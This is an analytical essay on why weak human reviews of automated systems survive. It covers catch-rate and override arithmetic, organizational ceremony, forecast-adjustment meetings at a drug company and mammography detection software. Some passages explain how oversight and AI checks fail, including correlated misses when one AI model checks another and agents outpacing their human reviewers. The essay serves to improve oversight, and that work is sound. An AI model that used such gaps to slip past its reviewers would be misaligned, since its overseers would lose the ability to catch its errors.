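# Why ineffective review rituals persist in organizations overseeing automated systems

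## What a review of an automated system is for, and when it is only a ceremony

Organizations use automated systems to score loan applications, read medical scans, rank job candidates and write software. Most also have someone check the output. A credit officer confirms the score, or an engineer approves the code before it goes live. These checks have names such as human oversight, quality control and "human in the loop", and managers, customers and lawmakers tend to count them as safeguards. Many are, but others continue for years although nobody can show that they stop many errors, and some make the results worse.

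A review is a step in which a person or a second system examines an automated output, or a claim that a system is safe, and can change, stop or accept it. Someone who only receives a copy of a decision is not reviewing it. A review still counts as one if it fails. A review is ceremonial when people carry it out and record it but it has almost no effect on what happens next.

In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) surveyed 122 studies of accountability for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They found that researchers refer to human oversight without stating who reviews the system, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it.

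The forms of review differ mainly in what happens if the reviewer does nothing. When a reviewer must approve each output, nothing takes effect until the approval comes. A reviewer who monitors a running system can intervene, but the system acts unless someone stops it. A periodic review examines a whole system at once, using records from many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions. Its "real-time" oversight covers both approval and monitoring. In "systemic" oversight, developers watch for trends and retrain or redesign the system, and in "compliance" oversight, officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

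An approver who isn't paying attention still produces a long record of approvals, but an inattentive monitor may leave no record. Periodic reviewers can find patterns that no single case reveals, such as a model treating one group of applicants worse than another. However, their reviews usually come too late to help the people whose cases the system has already decided.

### How a review prevents harm

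A review can prevent harm only if four things happen in order. A faulty output must reach the reviewer, the reviewer must notice the fault, the reviewer must act on it, and that action must keep the fault from taking effect.

Some faults can bypass a reviewer. Suppose that software examines head scans for bleeding and the hospital sends a radiologist only the scans that the software flags. She cannot find the bleeds that the software missed, however carefully she reads the scans she receives.

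Noticing is the part of a review that most people picture. Gaube and colleagues divide it into three requirements. The right information has to be available, and the reviewer has to detect the relevant cues in it and interpret them correctly. A reviewer who sees a risk score without the file behind it lacks the information she needs, however sharp she is.

To act on a problem, an overseer needs authority, skill and willingness, and an intervention that is feasible and has tolerable downsides. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers, so that each could see a problem and leave it to the other.

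The last condition, that a correction must last, gets less attention. Gaube and colleagues come closest to it when they ask whether an intervention addresses the risk in the current situation, but a correction can address that risk and still be undone later. For example, a clerk fixes a wrong address, and the nightly update restores the old one. Or a loan officer refuses an application, and a colleague resubmits it until another officer approves it.

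A review stops a fault only if reviewers notice it, they act on it, and the action holds, so the chances of these steps multiply. If reviewers notice 60% of the faulty outputs that reach them, act on half of those, and half of those actions hold, the review's catch rate is 15%, meaning that it stops or corrects 15% of the faulty outputs that reach it. Training reviewers to notice every fault would raise the catch rate only to 25%, because the losses at the later steps would remain. An organization that wants to repair a weak review therefore has to find out which step is failing, since a general call for more vigilance will often address the wrong one.

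### What a review is worth

Catching faults is only one side of the account. Reviewers also change outputs that were sound, and some of those changes make them worse. Such a change is a wrong override. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are faulty, *c* the catch rate, *L* the loss from a fault that gets through, *f* the share of sound outputs that suffer a wrong override, *K* the loss from each wrong override, and *h* the cost of reviewing one output. Compared with having no review, the net value per output is:

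*p·c·L − (1 − p)·f·K − h*

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty. She catches 15% of the faulty outputs and wrongly overrides 5% of the sound ones. A wrong override costs the organization *K*, and a missed fault costs 10*K*. She catches 3 faults, which saves 30*K*, and wrongly overrides 49 of the 980 sound outputs, which costs 49*K*. The review therefore leaves the organization 19*K* worse off, not counting her pay.

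Few organizations could see this from their own records, because they usually have only the approval rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers let through unchanged. The reviewer in the example changes 52 of 1,000 outputs, so her approval rate is 94.8%. The table compares her with three other reviewers facing the same outputs.

| Reviewer | Faults stopped | Sound outputs spoiled | Approval rate | Value before reviewing costs |
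|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the example | 3 | 49 | 94.8% | −19*K* |
| A perfect reviewer | 20 | 0 | 98% | +200*K* |
| A reviewer who changes only the wrong outputs | 0 | 20 | 98% | −20*K* |
| A rubber stamp | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The best and worst reviewers in the table have the same approval rate. This is possible because the approval rate equals 1 − *p·c* − (1 − *p*)·*f*, and a single number cannot determine both *c* and *f*. The reviewer who approves 94.8% looks the most demanding of the four but does nearly as much damage as the worst. A rate close to 100% doesn't prove that nobody is looking, either. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that reviewers may pass most outputs unchanged because the model is strong or because the review is ceremonial. More detailed records help only a little. At the company described in *AI Writes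 Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), about half of proposed code changes were approved without any written comment, which could happen after a careful reading or none.

Leaving aside the cost of reviewing, a review does more good than harm when the ratio of *c* to *f* exceeds (1 − *p*)·*K* / (*p·L*). In the example that threshold is 4.9, so a reviewer who spoils 5% of sound outputs has to catch at least 24.5% of the faulty ones to break even. The threshold falls as the cost of a missed fault rises. If a missed fault cost 100*K* instead of 10*K*, the same mediocre reviewer would save 300*K* and lose 49*K*, and the organization would be right to keep her despite her low catch rate.

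The catch rate also has to be the rate for the faults the system actually produces, which may be much harder to spot than faults in general. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains this for software, using a model from earlier research on fault tolerance. Let *b(x)* be the chance that the system makes a fault on case *x*, and *t(x)* the chance that the reviewer misses it. The share of cases with a missed fault is then the average of *b* times the average of *t*, plus their covariance. If the reviewer tends to miss faults on the same cases where the system tends to make them, the covariance is positive and more faults escape than the separate averages suggest.

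In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 cases are easy and 100 are hard. The system makes 2 faults among the easy cases and 18 among the hard ones. The reviewer misses 10% of faults in easy cases and 90% in hard ones. She would catch 82% of faults scattered evenly over all the cases, but she catches only 18% of the system's actual faults because most of them are in the hard cases, where she misses the most. Ghanem expects this overlap to be strongest where a second AI model checks the first and both learned from the same data. He presents the claim that builder, defender and tester fail together as a hypothesis still to be tested directly. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it either.

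### Which reviews are ceremonial

Two papers from 2026 give empty reviews new names. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) adapt the term "greenwashing" to describe using the phrase "human in the loop" to present a system in the best possible light. They advise anyone who sees the phrase to ask what effect the human has on decisions and whether any work demonstrates it. If the human has no evident effect, they conclude, the phrase is probably humanwashing. Kasneci and Kasneci use "fictional human oversight" to mean arrangements that look supervised although the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives.

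Humanwashing and fictional oversight overlap, but humanwashing is a fault in how people describe a system, while fictional oversight is a fault in the reviewer's position. Whether a review is ceremonial depends on its results, and a reviewer with ample time and full authority can still change nothing. The test in *Humanwashing* is also stricter than it looks, because a useful review that nobody has measured would fail it. Both papers argue about what to look for, as Kasneci and Kasneci say of theirs, and neither measures how common the problem is.

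If a review is defined by what happens next, that has to include what would happen to a faulty output. An inspector might approve every output of a very reliable system for a year in which none was faulty. Her review has changed nothing, so on a literal reading it is ceremonial. But if she would have stopped a faulty output, she is a safeguard, like a smoke alarm in a house that has not burned. Her log of approvals can't show whether she would have stopped one.

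Whether a review is ceremonial is separate from how hard the reviewer tries. Sincere reviewers often do change outputs but catch few faults, which makes the review ineffective but not ceremonial. The hard case is a fraud analyst who spends ten minutes on every transaction, in good faith, when the evidence that would expose a fraud is in another bank's records. She approves almost everything and could hardly do otherwise. Her review is ceremonial by the definition, which may seem unfair to her, but the label describes the step in the process and implies nothing about her conscientiousness. The right remedy is to give her access to the records, because trying harder would achieve nothing.

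Harmful reviews are usually not ceremonial, because they change a great deal. Good reviewers can also produce them. Suppose a review stops 60% of faults and spoils 2% of sound outputs. With 20 faults per 1,000 outputs and the same costs as before, it gains 120*K* and loses about 20*K*. If the developer then improves the system so that faults fall to 2 per 1,000, the same review gains 12*K* and still loses about 20*K*. The review has become harmful even though the reviewers work just as well, so an organization that evaluated it only at the start would still believe it was useful.

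Deterrence is the easiest benefit to overlook. A company buys machine translations from a supplier and may reject a whole batch for one serious mistake. Its inspector has read samples every week for two years and has rejected nothing. Her inspection looks like a ceremony, yet the supplier may be checking its own work thoroughly only because she reads those samples. If the share of faulty outputs would be *p*₀ without the inspection and is *p* with it, deterrence adds (*p*₀ − *p*)·*L* to the benefit, which a count of rejections does not capture. To measure this effect, the company could choose half of the batches at random, announce that it will not inspect them, and compare the faults in the two halves. Deterrence works only if someone upstream knows of the inspection and can respond to it. A credit model produces the same scores whether or not a clerk will look at them, and a supplier who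 learns that the inspector never rejects anything has little reason to fear her.

Some people value a review for dignity or legitimacy. An applicant whom a scoring system has refused a benefit may want an official to read her file, listen to her and give reasons, even if the refusal stands. Wilson and colleagues cite the philosopher Linda Eggert, who treats compliance, dignity and responsibility as separate problems for human control of machines. If such hearings reversed 1 refusal in 100, they might be close to ceremonial as a way of correcting errors, but they would still be real hearings if the official listened, had the power to reverse the decision, and gave reasons the applicant could use in an appeal. A line in her file reading "reviewed by an officer", which she never sees, gives her none of that. Anyone who defends a review on these grounds should be able to say whom it helps and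 how.

### Ceremony in the sociology of organizations

The classic argument that organizations keep procedures for reasons other than their results is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). It argues that organizations adopt formal structures (departments, rules, programs) partly because the surrounding society regards them as proper. Most theorists had assumed that organizations adopt them because they coordinate work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan called society's beliefs about these structures "myths", meaning that people take the structures for granted as legitimate without evaluating what they accomplish, whether or not the beliefs are true. Conforming brings an organization legitimacy and resources and helps protect it from charges of negligence. Their examples include No Smoking signs, which offer this protection even if nobody enforces them, and econometric analyses,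 which help to justify a plan even if nobody reads them.

Conforming to such expectations can interfere with the actual work. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations cope by decoupling, which means maintaining a lasting gap between formal procedures and what people do. A "logic of confidence" keeps the gap comfortable, as colleagues and outsiders assume that everyone is acting competently and in good faith, and overlook anomalies. Inspection threatens this because an inspector may find the gap. Meyer and Rowan write that institutionalized organizations therefore "minimize and ceremonialize inspection and evaluation". They add that accreditors, boards and government agencies often go along, since taking credentials at face value is easier and more stable than checking.

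A review of an automated system is a form of inspection, and society expects it, so it is a likely candidate for ceremony. Meyer and Rowan's theory also suggests that ceremony should be most common in organizations whose output is hard to appraise, such as schools, and least common in those whose output buyers can easily judge. Warehouse managers learn within days that a forecast was wrong, but a court that detains a defendant never learns what he would have done if released, so a useless review should last longer in the court. However, Meyer and Rowan offered propositions with illustrations and asked others to test them. Their paper explains why ceremonial inspection could be stable, but it is not evidence that any particular review is ceremonial.

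In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, makes a related argument about auditing. From the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread well beyond company accounts to hospitals, teaching, technology and the environment. Power traces this growth to political demands for accountability, and his subtitle calls the results "rituals of verification". Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, grants that Power's terms have been extraordinarily successful but rejects his thesis. The popularity of a phrase is indeed poor evidence that a whole society has changed. But explaining ceremonial reviews requires only the narrower point that checks can multiply because people demand accountability, whether or not the checks find anything.

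In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, people do not do what the policy prescribes. For example, a rule requires officers to read every file, but they click "approve" without opening them. In means–ends decoupling, people follow the policy but it does not serve its goal, as when the officers read every file in full and still miss the faults. Bromley and Powell consider means–ends decoupling the more prevalent and consequential of the two. Pressure for accountability pushes organizations to carry out the policies they have announced, but it does not make those policies effective.

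A review can become ceremonial because of a gap between policy and practice or a gap between means and ends, and the remedies differ. Supervisors can close the first gap by enforcing the rule, for instance with minimum reading times. If the gap is between means and ends, the same enforcement makes reviewers spend more time reading without catching more faults. According to Bromley and Powell, organizations that try to monitor activities whose link to their goals is unclear tend to reform endlessly and develop more complex internal structures, and their resources often drift away from the core goals. Adding a committee to review the reviewers would be an example of this added complexity.

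Meyer and Rowan themselves raise a serious objection to treating all this as failure. They take no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society badly. Ceremony can bind people to act in good faith and to make things work behind the scenes, and they write that the confidence it creates is "in no way fraudulent". *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the objection more structure. It uses "decoupling" differently, to mean producing text without the human work that used to go into it, but its account of why that work matters fits reviews well. A judge's written reasons can be evidence that the judge considered the arguments, writing them can induce the judge to deliberate, and the lawful procedure behind them is part of what makes the judgment binding.

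A review can be valuable in several ways. Its record may be evidence of care, checking scans may teach a junior radiologist to read them, and an official's decision may give a refusal its legal force. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour observe that people can rely on the same practice without agreeing on why it is valuable. This probably helps explain how weak reviews survive. A manager may support a review because it reassures customers, a regulator because it is supposed to catch errors, and a senior professional because it trains the juniors. As long as nobody has to state the review's purpose, evidence that it fails at one of these leaves people with other reasons to keep it.

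The objection justifies keeping a review that catches little if it serves another purpose that is worth the cost, including wrong overrides. Much of that value disappears if the reviewers click through without checking, because the junior radiologist learns nothing and the record is no longer evidence of anything. But no such purpose justifies counting the review as protection against errors. Suppose an automatic test stops 10 of the 20 faults in the earlier example, and managers switch it off because a person now looks at every output. If that person approves everything, they spoil no outputs, but 10 more faults get through, at a cost of 100*K*.

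## Two reviews that outlasted the evidence against them

Researchers have followed two workflows long enough to show how a weak review can last. At a drug company, managers revised a computer's sales forecasts every month. In American clinics, radiologists read mammograms with software that marks suspicious spots. Both reviews involved real decisions, since the managers changed most of the forecasts and the radiologists had to accept or dismiss the marks. But much of the work brought no measurable benefit, and it continued for years after researchers published evidence against it.

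### A drug company's monthly forecasts

Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, describe the British subsidiary of an American company that sells medicines for people and animals. The subsidiary bought a forecasting program in about 1997 and used it until 2015. Before that, its staff had often made forecasts by drawing a line with a ruler on a printed sales graph. The researchers began their fieldwork in 2004. Their team interviewed seven people who worked on the forecasts, watched two of the meetings that settled them, and obtained a sample of more than 3,000 forecasts and the demand that followed.

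The company's factories needed demand forecasts two months ahead for about 350 products. On paper, a logistics manager corrected the sales history for months when a product had run out, and the program extended the past pattern into a baseline forecast. Managers then met to adjust the baseline for market intelligence, meaning news that past sales could not reflect, such as the result of a tender or a competitor's plans.

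In practice, the forecasters often replaced the program's baseline before the meeting. They believed that sales of a medicine climb slowly, level off, and fall once the patent expires, but the program could only extend a straight line. So they shortened the sales history, sometimes to as little as six months, until the line fitted the recent past. If the result still looked wrong, they dragged the line with the mouse. One forecaster admitted not knowing how the program calculated anything, and the company had lost the manual long before.

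Logistics, marketing, finance and sales staff then discussed the new baseline at one of 17 monthly meetings, each for a different group of products, and had to agree on a final number. The meetings took about 80 person-hours a month, or roughly 14 person-minutes per product. When the group discussed animal medicines, nobody challenged the product manager, who knew the market very well, but at a meeting about a human medicine, the participants looked for a reason behind every movement in the last three months of sales. One person explained a strong November by saying, "We always do better in November", and then remembered that sales had not been better the previous November.

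Nobody had kept the program's original forecasts, so Fildes and Goodwin simulated the replaced baselines by running a similar commercial program on two years of demand for 136 of the products. The simulated baselines had a median error of 14.8%, compared with 14.5% for the baselines the forecasters had made by hand, so the forecasters' effort had left accuracy about the same. The company's own program may have been more accurate than the simulation, which had only those two years of history to work from.

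The meetings did more good. They changed 62.3% of the baseline forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin measured the effect as forecast value added, which is the percentage by which a step reduces the error left by the previous step.

| Changes made at the meetings | Share that improved the forecast | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51.3% | +5.2% |
| Upward | 46% | −10.7% |
| Downward | 59% | +20.1% |

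Only about half of the changes made a forecast more accurate, but the successful ones tended to be larger, so the meetings helped overall. Cuts of less than 10% had a value added of 3.4%, compared with 25.1% for cuts of between 10% and 50%. A manager who cuts a forecast by a third probably knows something that the sales history does not show. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the poor record of upward changes to optimism. The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of downward changes because it leaves out nine forecasts that the meetings had set to zero for products that then sold.

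The reviews were therefore only partly wasteful. The company could have dropped the handmade baselines with almost no loss of accuracy, and many of the upward changes were wrong overrides. A rule that let the meetings lower forecasts but not raise them might have kept most of the benefit, although a manager who wanted a higher number could have got round it by raising the baseline beforehand. The meetings may also have had some value apart from accuracy, because senior managers had insisted that every department agree to the forecasts and own them jointly, and a company can plan more easily around one number than around four. But that does not justify the work that forecasters did alone beforehand.

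Such habits were common elsewhere. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, had already examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and reported that managers adjusted far too many of them. The drug company took part in the larger project behind that article. In a survey the two also published in 2007, forecasters in various companies said that, on average, they adjusted 67% of their statistical forecasts or averaged them with their own judgment. Only 44% said they checked whether their changes improved accuracy. Evidence against this practice was in print eight years before the drug company retired its program.

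### Why nobody inside the company stopped it

The managers had chosen forecasting as a project for Six Sigma, a method that uses data to remove defects from business processes, because it took so much effort and they worried about the errors. But the project did not change how the program was used or how the meetings were structured. When one of the researchers suggested that the company might have the wrong kind of program and needed one built around product life cycles, the managers were skeptical.

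Fildes and Goodwin explain this by the interests of the people involved, all of whom benefited from the practice. The vendor could sell every customer the same standard methods, because customers could adjust the forecasts by hand, and users who had changed a forecast themselves were less likely to blame the program when it was wrong. Product managers gained some prestige by showing their expertise at the meetings, and could push a forecast in the direction that suited them. Logistics managers could present a forecast line that looked convincing to colleagues who expected every bump in a graph to have a cause. Senior managers received forecasts that were on time, agreed by every department and apparently produced by advanced software. People in the company called the results "System forecasts", although the program's own methods had played a limited part in them.

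Even the program's main weakness helped to keep it in use. It could draw only straight lines, so anybody who wanted to change a forecast had a respectable reason to do so. Replacing the program would have required senior managers to spend money and logistics managers to learn something new, and it would have threatened everyone's control over the numbers.

This account is plausible, but it is based on a single company and partly on the researchers' interpretation of interviews. Almost any arrangement that has lasted will seem to have suited the people who kept it. The missing records are a firmer part of the explanation. Every month the managers could see how far the final forecasts had missed, but they could not compare those errors with the program's own because they had thrown its forecasts away. One logistics manager described the company as "good on reporting error levels, but not good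 on using the data".

Those missing records also qualify an implication of Meyer and Rowan's theory, that useless reviews should end quickly where results are easy to judge. Demand for medicines is easy to observe, and the managers' two-month forecasts could soon be checked against sales. But the sales figures could only show how well the whole process had worked. Learning that the handmade baselines were pointless would have required saving the automatic ones and comparing the two, and no one was assigned to do that.

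In 2011 managers at headquarters, who thought the company's mix of regional forecasting methods inefficient, set up a small central team to check and combine the forecasts. Two years later the company chose SAP-APO, planning software from the German firm SAP, for all its regions, largely because it was already adopting SAP's products for other work. It did not test competing forecasting methods first, and Fildes and Goodwin note that SAP-APO was known to have weak forecasting methods. The company gave little weight to the British staff's satisfaction with the old program. One heavy user of the old program complained that the new one had less flexible graphs.

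The new software did not let users change its parameters, so forecasters lost one way of replacing the baseline, though they could still adjust a forecast after it appeared. The company had dropped some of its least useful work without measuring the value of that work. A manager who led the change estimated that forecasts for established products were now 70% statistics and 30% judgment, and that the average error had fallen by about 7 percentage points, but had no data to support the second estimate.

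### Software that marks mammograms

Clinics use mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, to screen women who have no symptoms. Computer-aided detection software marks areas of the image that might be cancer, and the radiologist examines those areas and decides whether any need further tests. The software is meant to help radiologists find cancers they would otherwise overlook.

That review is laborious. The early programs put up to four marks on an average screening mammogram, and cancer is rare among the women screened. Radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every one that corresponded to a cancer. They had to dismiss almost all the marks to avoid sending large numbers of healthy women for tests.

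The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first of these programs in 1998, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. By 2001, clinics were using the software on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Congress had passed a law in December 2000 requiring Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, to pay extra for it. *The Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000*, a summary of the law for the medical device industry, gives the payment as $15 per examination from April 2001. From 2002, Medicare set the amount in its regular fee schedule.

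The American College of Radiology, radiologists' own professional body, had opposed the idea. *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*, published on the radiology news site AuntMinnie the week after the vote, reports the college's complaint that the bill served vendors and would tie screening to technology that nobody had shown to find more cancers. The college warned that "corporate interests, rather than scientific study" would decide what care was appropriate. Only one company then had an approved program on the market. Manufacturers of digital mammography machines also had a stake, because the same legislation raised payments for digital mammography. The head of one, Fischer Imaging, told Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR* that his firm and GE Medical Systems were backing the higher payments. GE declined to confirm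 this. A breast cancer charity also supported the legislation.

Clinics had reason to welcome the money, because a preliminary study of seven large institutions, cited in the same AuntMinnie report, had found that Medicare's mammography payments would have to triple for the institutions to break even. Most of the extra fee went to whoever owned the equipment. AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) puts the fee at $19.13 from March 2003, of which $15.82 was for the technical side and $3.31 for the radiologist's work.

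Use then grew quickly. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of Medicare screening mammograms rose by 2%, while the number read with the software rose by 91%, to 74% of the total, according to *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010). In *AIM*, a 2010 Health Imaging article, the physician and researcher Joshua Fenton said that use "skyrocketed after Congress mandated coverage in 2000". The payment was probably not the only cause. Clinics were switching from film to digital images in the same years, and digital images can go to the software without being scanned.

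### What the comparisons found

Doubts about the software became serious in 2007, when Fenton and colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using the software during that time, so the researchers could compare their results before and after. The share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms stayed about the same, at 4.15 before the change and 4.20 after it. The researchers estimated that clinics using the software would recall 157 women and take biopsies from 15 for each additional cancer found. However, only 156 of the women screened with the software turned out to have cancer, too few to rule out a modest improvement in the share of cancers caught. A 2011 study, summarized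 in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, again linked the software to more recalls and no increase in that share.

A much larger comparison followed in September 2015 from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a group of mammography registries that had also supplied the data for the 2007 study. It covered 625,625 digital screening mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. The radiologists used the software for 495,818 of them and read the other 129,807 without it. The researchers linked the mammograms to cancer registries to see which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year, including women the radiologist had cleared.

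Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared 91.6% of the other women with it and 91.4% without it. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the software appears to have made no difference to accuracy. The researchers estimated that it cost the country more than $400 million a year, at roughly $7 per examination for Medicare and over $20 for many private insurers.

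Among the 107 radiologists who sometimes read with the software and sometimes without, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Some radiologists may have relaxed when the software left an area unmarked. But they read only 12% of their images without the software, and the researchers advised caution about this subgroup result.

The ASCO Post, a cancer newspaper, reported on a 2013 study that linked the software to about $279 million of Medicare spending during the study period. Around two-fifths of that sum paid for further tests and treatment rather than fees.

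### The case for the software

Defenders of the software could also cite favorable results. DOTmed, a trade publication, described a 2004 study in which detection of very small invasive cancers rose by 164%, and a 2009 meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies. The meta-analysis estimated that using the software on 100,000 women would find 50 more cancers, but would also cause 1,190 more false alarms and lead to biopsies for 80 more healthy women. That is about 24 false alarms for each extra cancer, which many women would accept. The 157 recalls per cancer that Fenton and colleagues estimated in 2007 would be much harder to accept. If the consortium's 2015 figures are right, the software finds no extra cancers to justify the false alarms.

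A large British trial also seemed to favor the software. Britain's screening program has two people read each mammogram, and according to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*, one reader with the software did about as well as two without it. This is a useful result for a health service short of radiologists. But the trial had no group in which one person read without the software, so it could not show what the software added to a single reader's work, which the American studies tried to measure.

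Another argument concerned ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are still confined to a milk duct. In the 2015 comparison, radiologists found more of it with the software (1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms) than without it (0.9). Doctors disagree about whether finding more of it helps women, because some of these growths would never have become dangerous. Radiology Business summarized the favorable view, that finding it goes along with fewer interval cancers, which come to light between screenings. The 2015 figures don't support this view. Interval cancers were slightly more common with the software (0.76 per 1,000) than without it (0.62), though this difference, too, could be due to chance.

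The best objection to the American studies is that nobody assigned the software at random. Clinics that bought it may have differed from those that did not, and radiologists may have used it more for women whose images were hard to read, which would make it look worse than it was. In the 2015 comparison, about 83% of the women screened with the software were non-Hispanic white, against 49% of the others. The researchers adjusted for race, age, the time since the last mammogram and other factors, but could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

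Optimists had said that the software would raise detection by 20%. After adjustment, the 2015 data are compatible with anything from a 16% fall to a 15% rise. Hidden differences between the groups might mask a small benefit, but they would have to be substantial to mask a 20% rise. The finding applies only to the programs of that time, in which engineers specified by hand the features that the software looked for. Newer systems learn from the images themselves, and one of them did better when Gommers and colleagues tested it in a Swedish randomized trial published in 2026.

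### How the software outlived its reputation

After the 2015 results, Fenton argued in an editorial that Medicare should stop covering the software, Imaging Technology News (2015) reported. Joann Elmore, an expert on diagnostic accuracy at the University of Washington, said in the Los Angeles Times' *High-tech mammogram tool doesn't boost cancer detection, study shows* (2015) that women should not have to pay for it.

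Clinics kept using the detection software. John Keen, a radiologist in Chicago, and his colleagues began surveying American facilities in 2008. According to MedImaging International's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017), they telephoned a random sample of 400 of the roughly 8,500 facilities on the FDA's list and asked whether each used digital mammography and the software. In 2016 they checked the facilities' websites before calling. Among facilities with digital equipment, Radiology Business reported, 91.4% used the software in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. Keen's group had expected a decline. The survey recorded whether facilities used the software, but not how closely their radiologists looked at the marks.

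Keen and colleagues suggested that radiologists valued the software for finding microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. They also thought that some radiologists did not know about the consortium's results or did not accept them. The survey covered what facilities did, not why, so both explanations are guesses, but they are reasonable ones. A radiologist who has seen the software mark a cancer she had missed will remember it more clearly than the thousands of false marks she has dismissed.

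Insurers read the same literature and reached opposite conclusions. AuntMinnie's *Oregon CAD flare-up subsides, but questions remain* describes how ODS Companies, an insurer in Portland, planned to stop paying for the software after a negative study. It soon withdrew the plan, saying it had reviewed the current research. Kaiser Permanente, which runs both a health plan and clinics, refused separate payment, arguing that the software "does not add any clinically significant benefits".

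In January 2017, Medicare stopped paying clinics a separate fee for using computer-aided detection with mammography. The American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes American doctors use, deleted the two codes for computer-aided detection and included the software in its new mammography codes, according to a notice from the insurer EmblemHealth (2016). AuntMinnie's *CMS releases 2017 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* describes Medicare's rule for that year, which bundled the two services in the same way. Radiology Today told its readers to bill Medicare with the same codes whether or not they had used the software.

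The new codes did not forbid the software or rule on whether it worked, and they gave clinics no reason to switch it off, since a clinic that did so would receive the same payment as before. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, a review from January 2021, remarks in passing that radiologists still read most American screening mammograms with such software, but it does not base this on a count. If the remark is right, the fee helps explain why clinics adopted the software but not why they kept it. Medicare's payment had already fallen from $19.13 in 2003 to about $7 by 2015, and Keen's surveys show no sign that clinics lost interest as it fell.

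### What the cases share and where they differ

In both cases, the people who measured the review could not change it. Fildes and Goodwin were visitors at the drug company, and the consortium's researchers did not run the clinics or set Medicare's fees. The managers and clinics that could have changed the reviews had reasons besides accuracy to keep them, such as control over a number or a fee. Both reviews eventually changed for administrative reasons. Headquarters wanted one software system for all regions, and the medical association rewrote its billing codes.

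People failed in opposite ways in the two workflows. The managers trusted the machine too little and overrode forecasts they should have left alone. The radiologists' software flagged far too much, and they had to ignore nearly all of its marks to do their jobs. The drug company needed fewer overrides, and only from people with real news about the market. Telling the radiologists to override the software less would have led them to recall thousands of healthy women. They needed software with fewer false marks, or no software at all.

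The cases also differ in what people could have known. The drug company never compared its forecasts with the ones it had discarded, so ignorance explains much of why its review persisted. Radiologists had large published comparisons from 2007 onward, yet most clinics still used the software nine years later. Having a comparison is therefore not always enough to end a weak review.

The two reviews also differed in who bore the consequences. The drug company paid for its own wasted meetings and surplus stock, which gave its senior managers at least some reason to want a better process. A clinic that used the detection software collected the fee, while insurers paid for the extra tests and women went through the extra biopsies.

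## When reviewers catch errors and when they stop looking

Radiologists using the old detection software had to dismiss false marks all day. Many reviewers of automated systems have the reverse problem, because nearly all the outputs are sound and they have to stop the rare one that isn't. People who take on this work in good faith tend to get worse at it. Some reviewers keep catching errors, partly because of their working conditions.

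### The irony of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covers industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, is the classic account of the problem. Engineers automate a process because a machine can run it better than a person can, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over if it fails. This leaves people with a task they do badly and takes away the practice that would help them do it.

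Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that found even highly motivated people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that monitoring requires an automatic alarm, but then somebody must notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators log readings was a traditional way to keep them attentive, but she observed that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

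Operators also lose skill without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the expert may have become a novice again, and he has to take over just when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, and that later generations would never acquire the same skills.

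Even an alert expert would struggle to monitor a computer's decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so an operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is also unclear whose decision should prevail when the two disagree.

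Her paper is a short argument based on other people's experiments, and the half-hour limit applies to displays where almost nothing happens, whereas a software developer approving an AI's commands has plenty to look at. Her point about skill is easier to apply to AI oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than its user can read them, and the text is fluent even when wrong. The paper cites research in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

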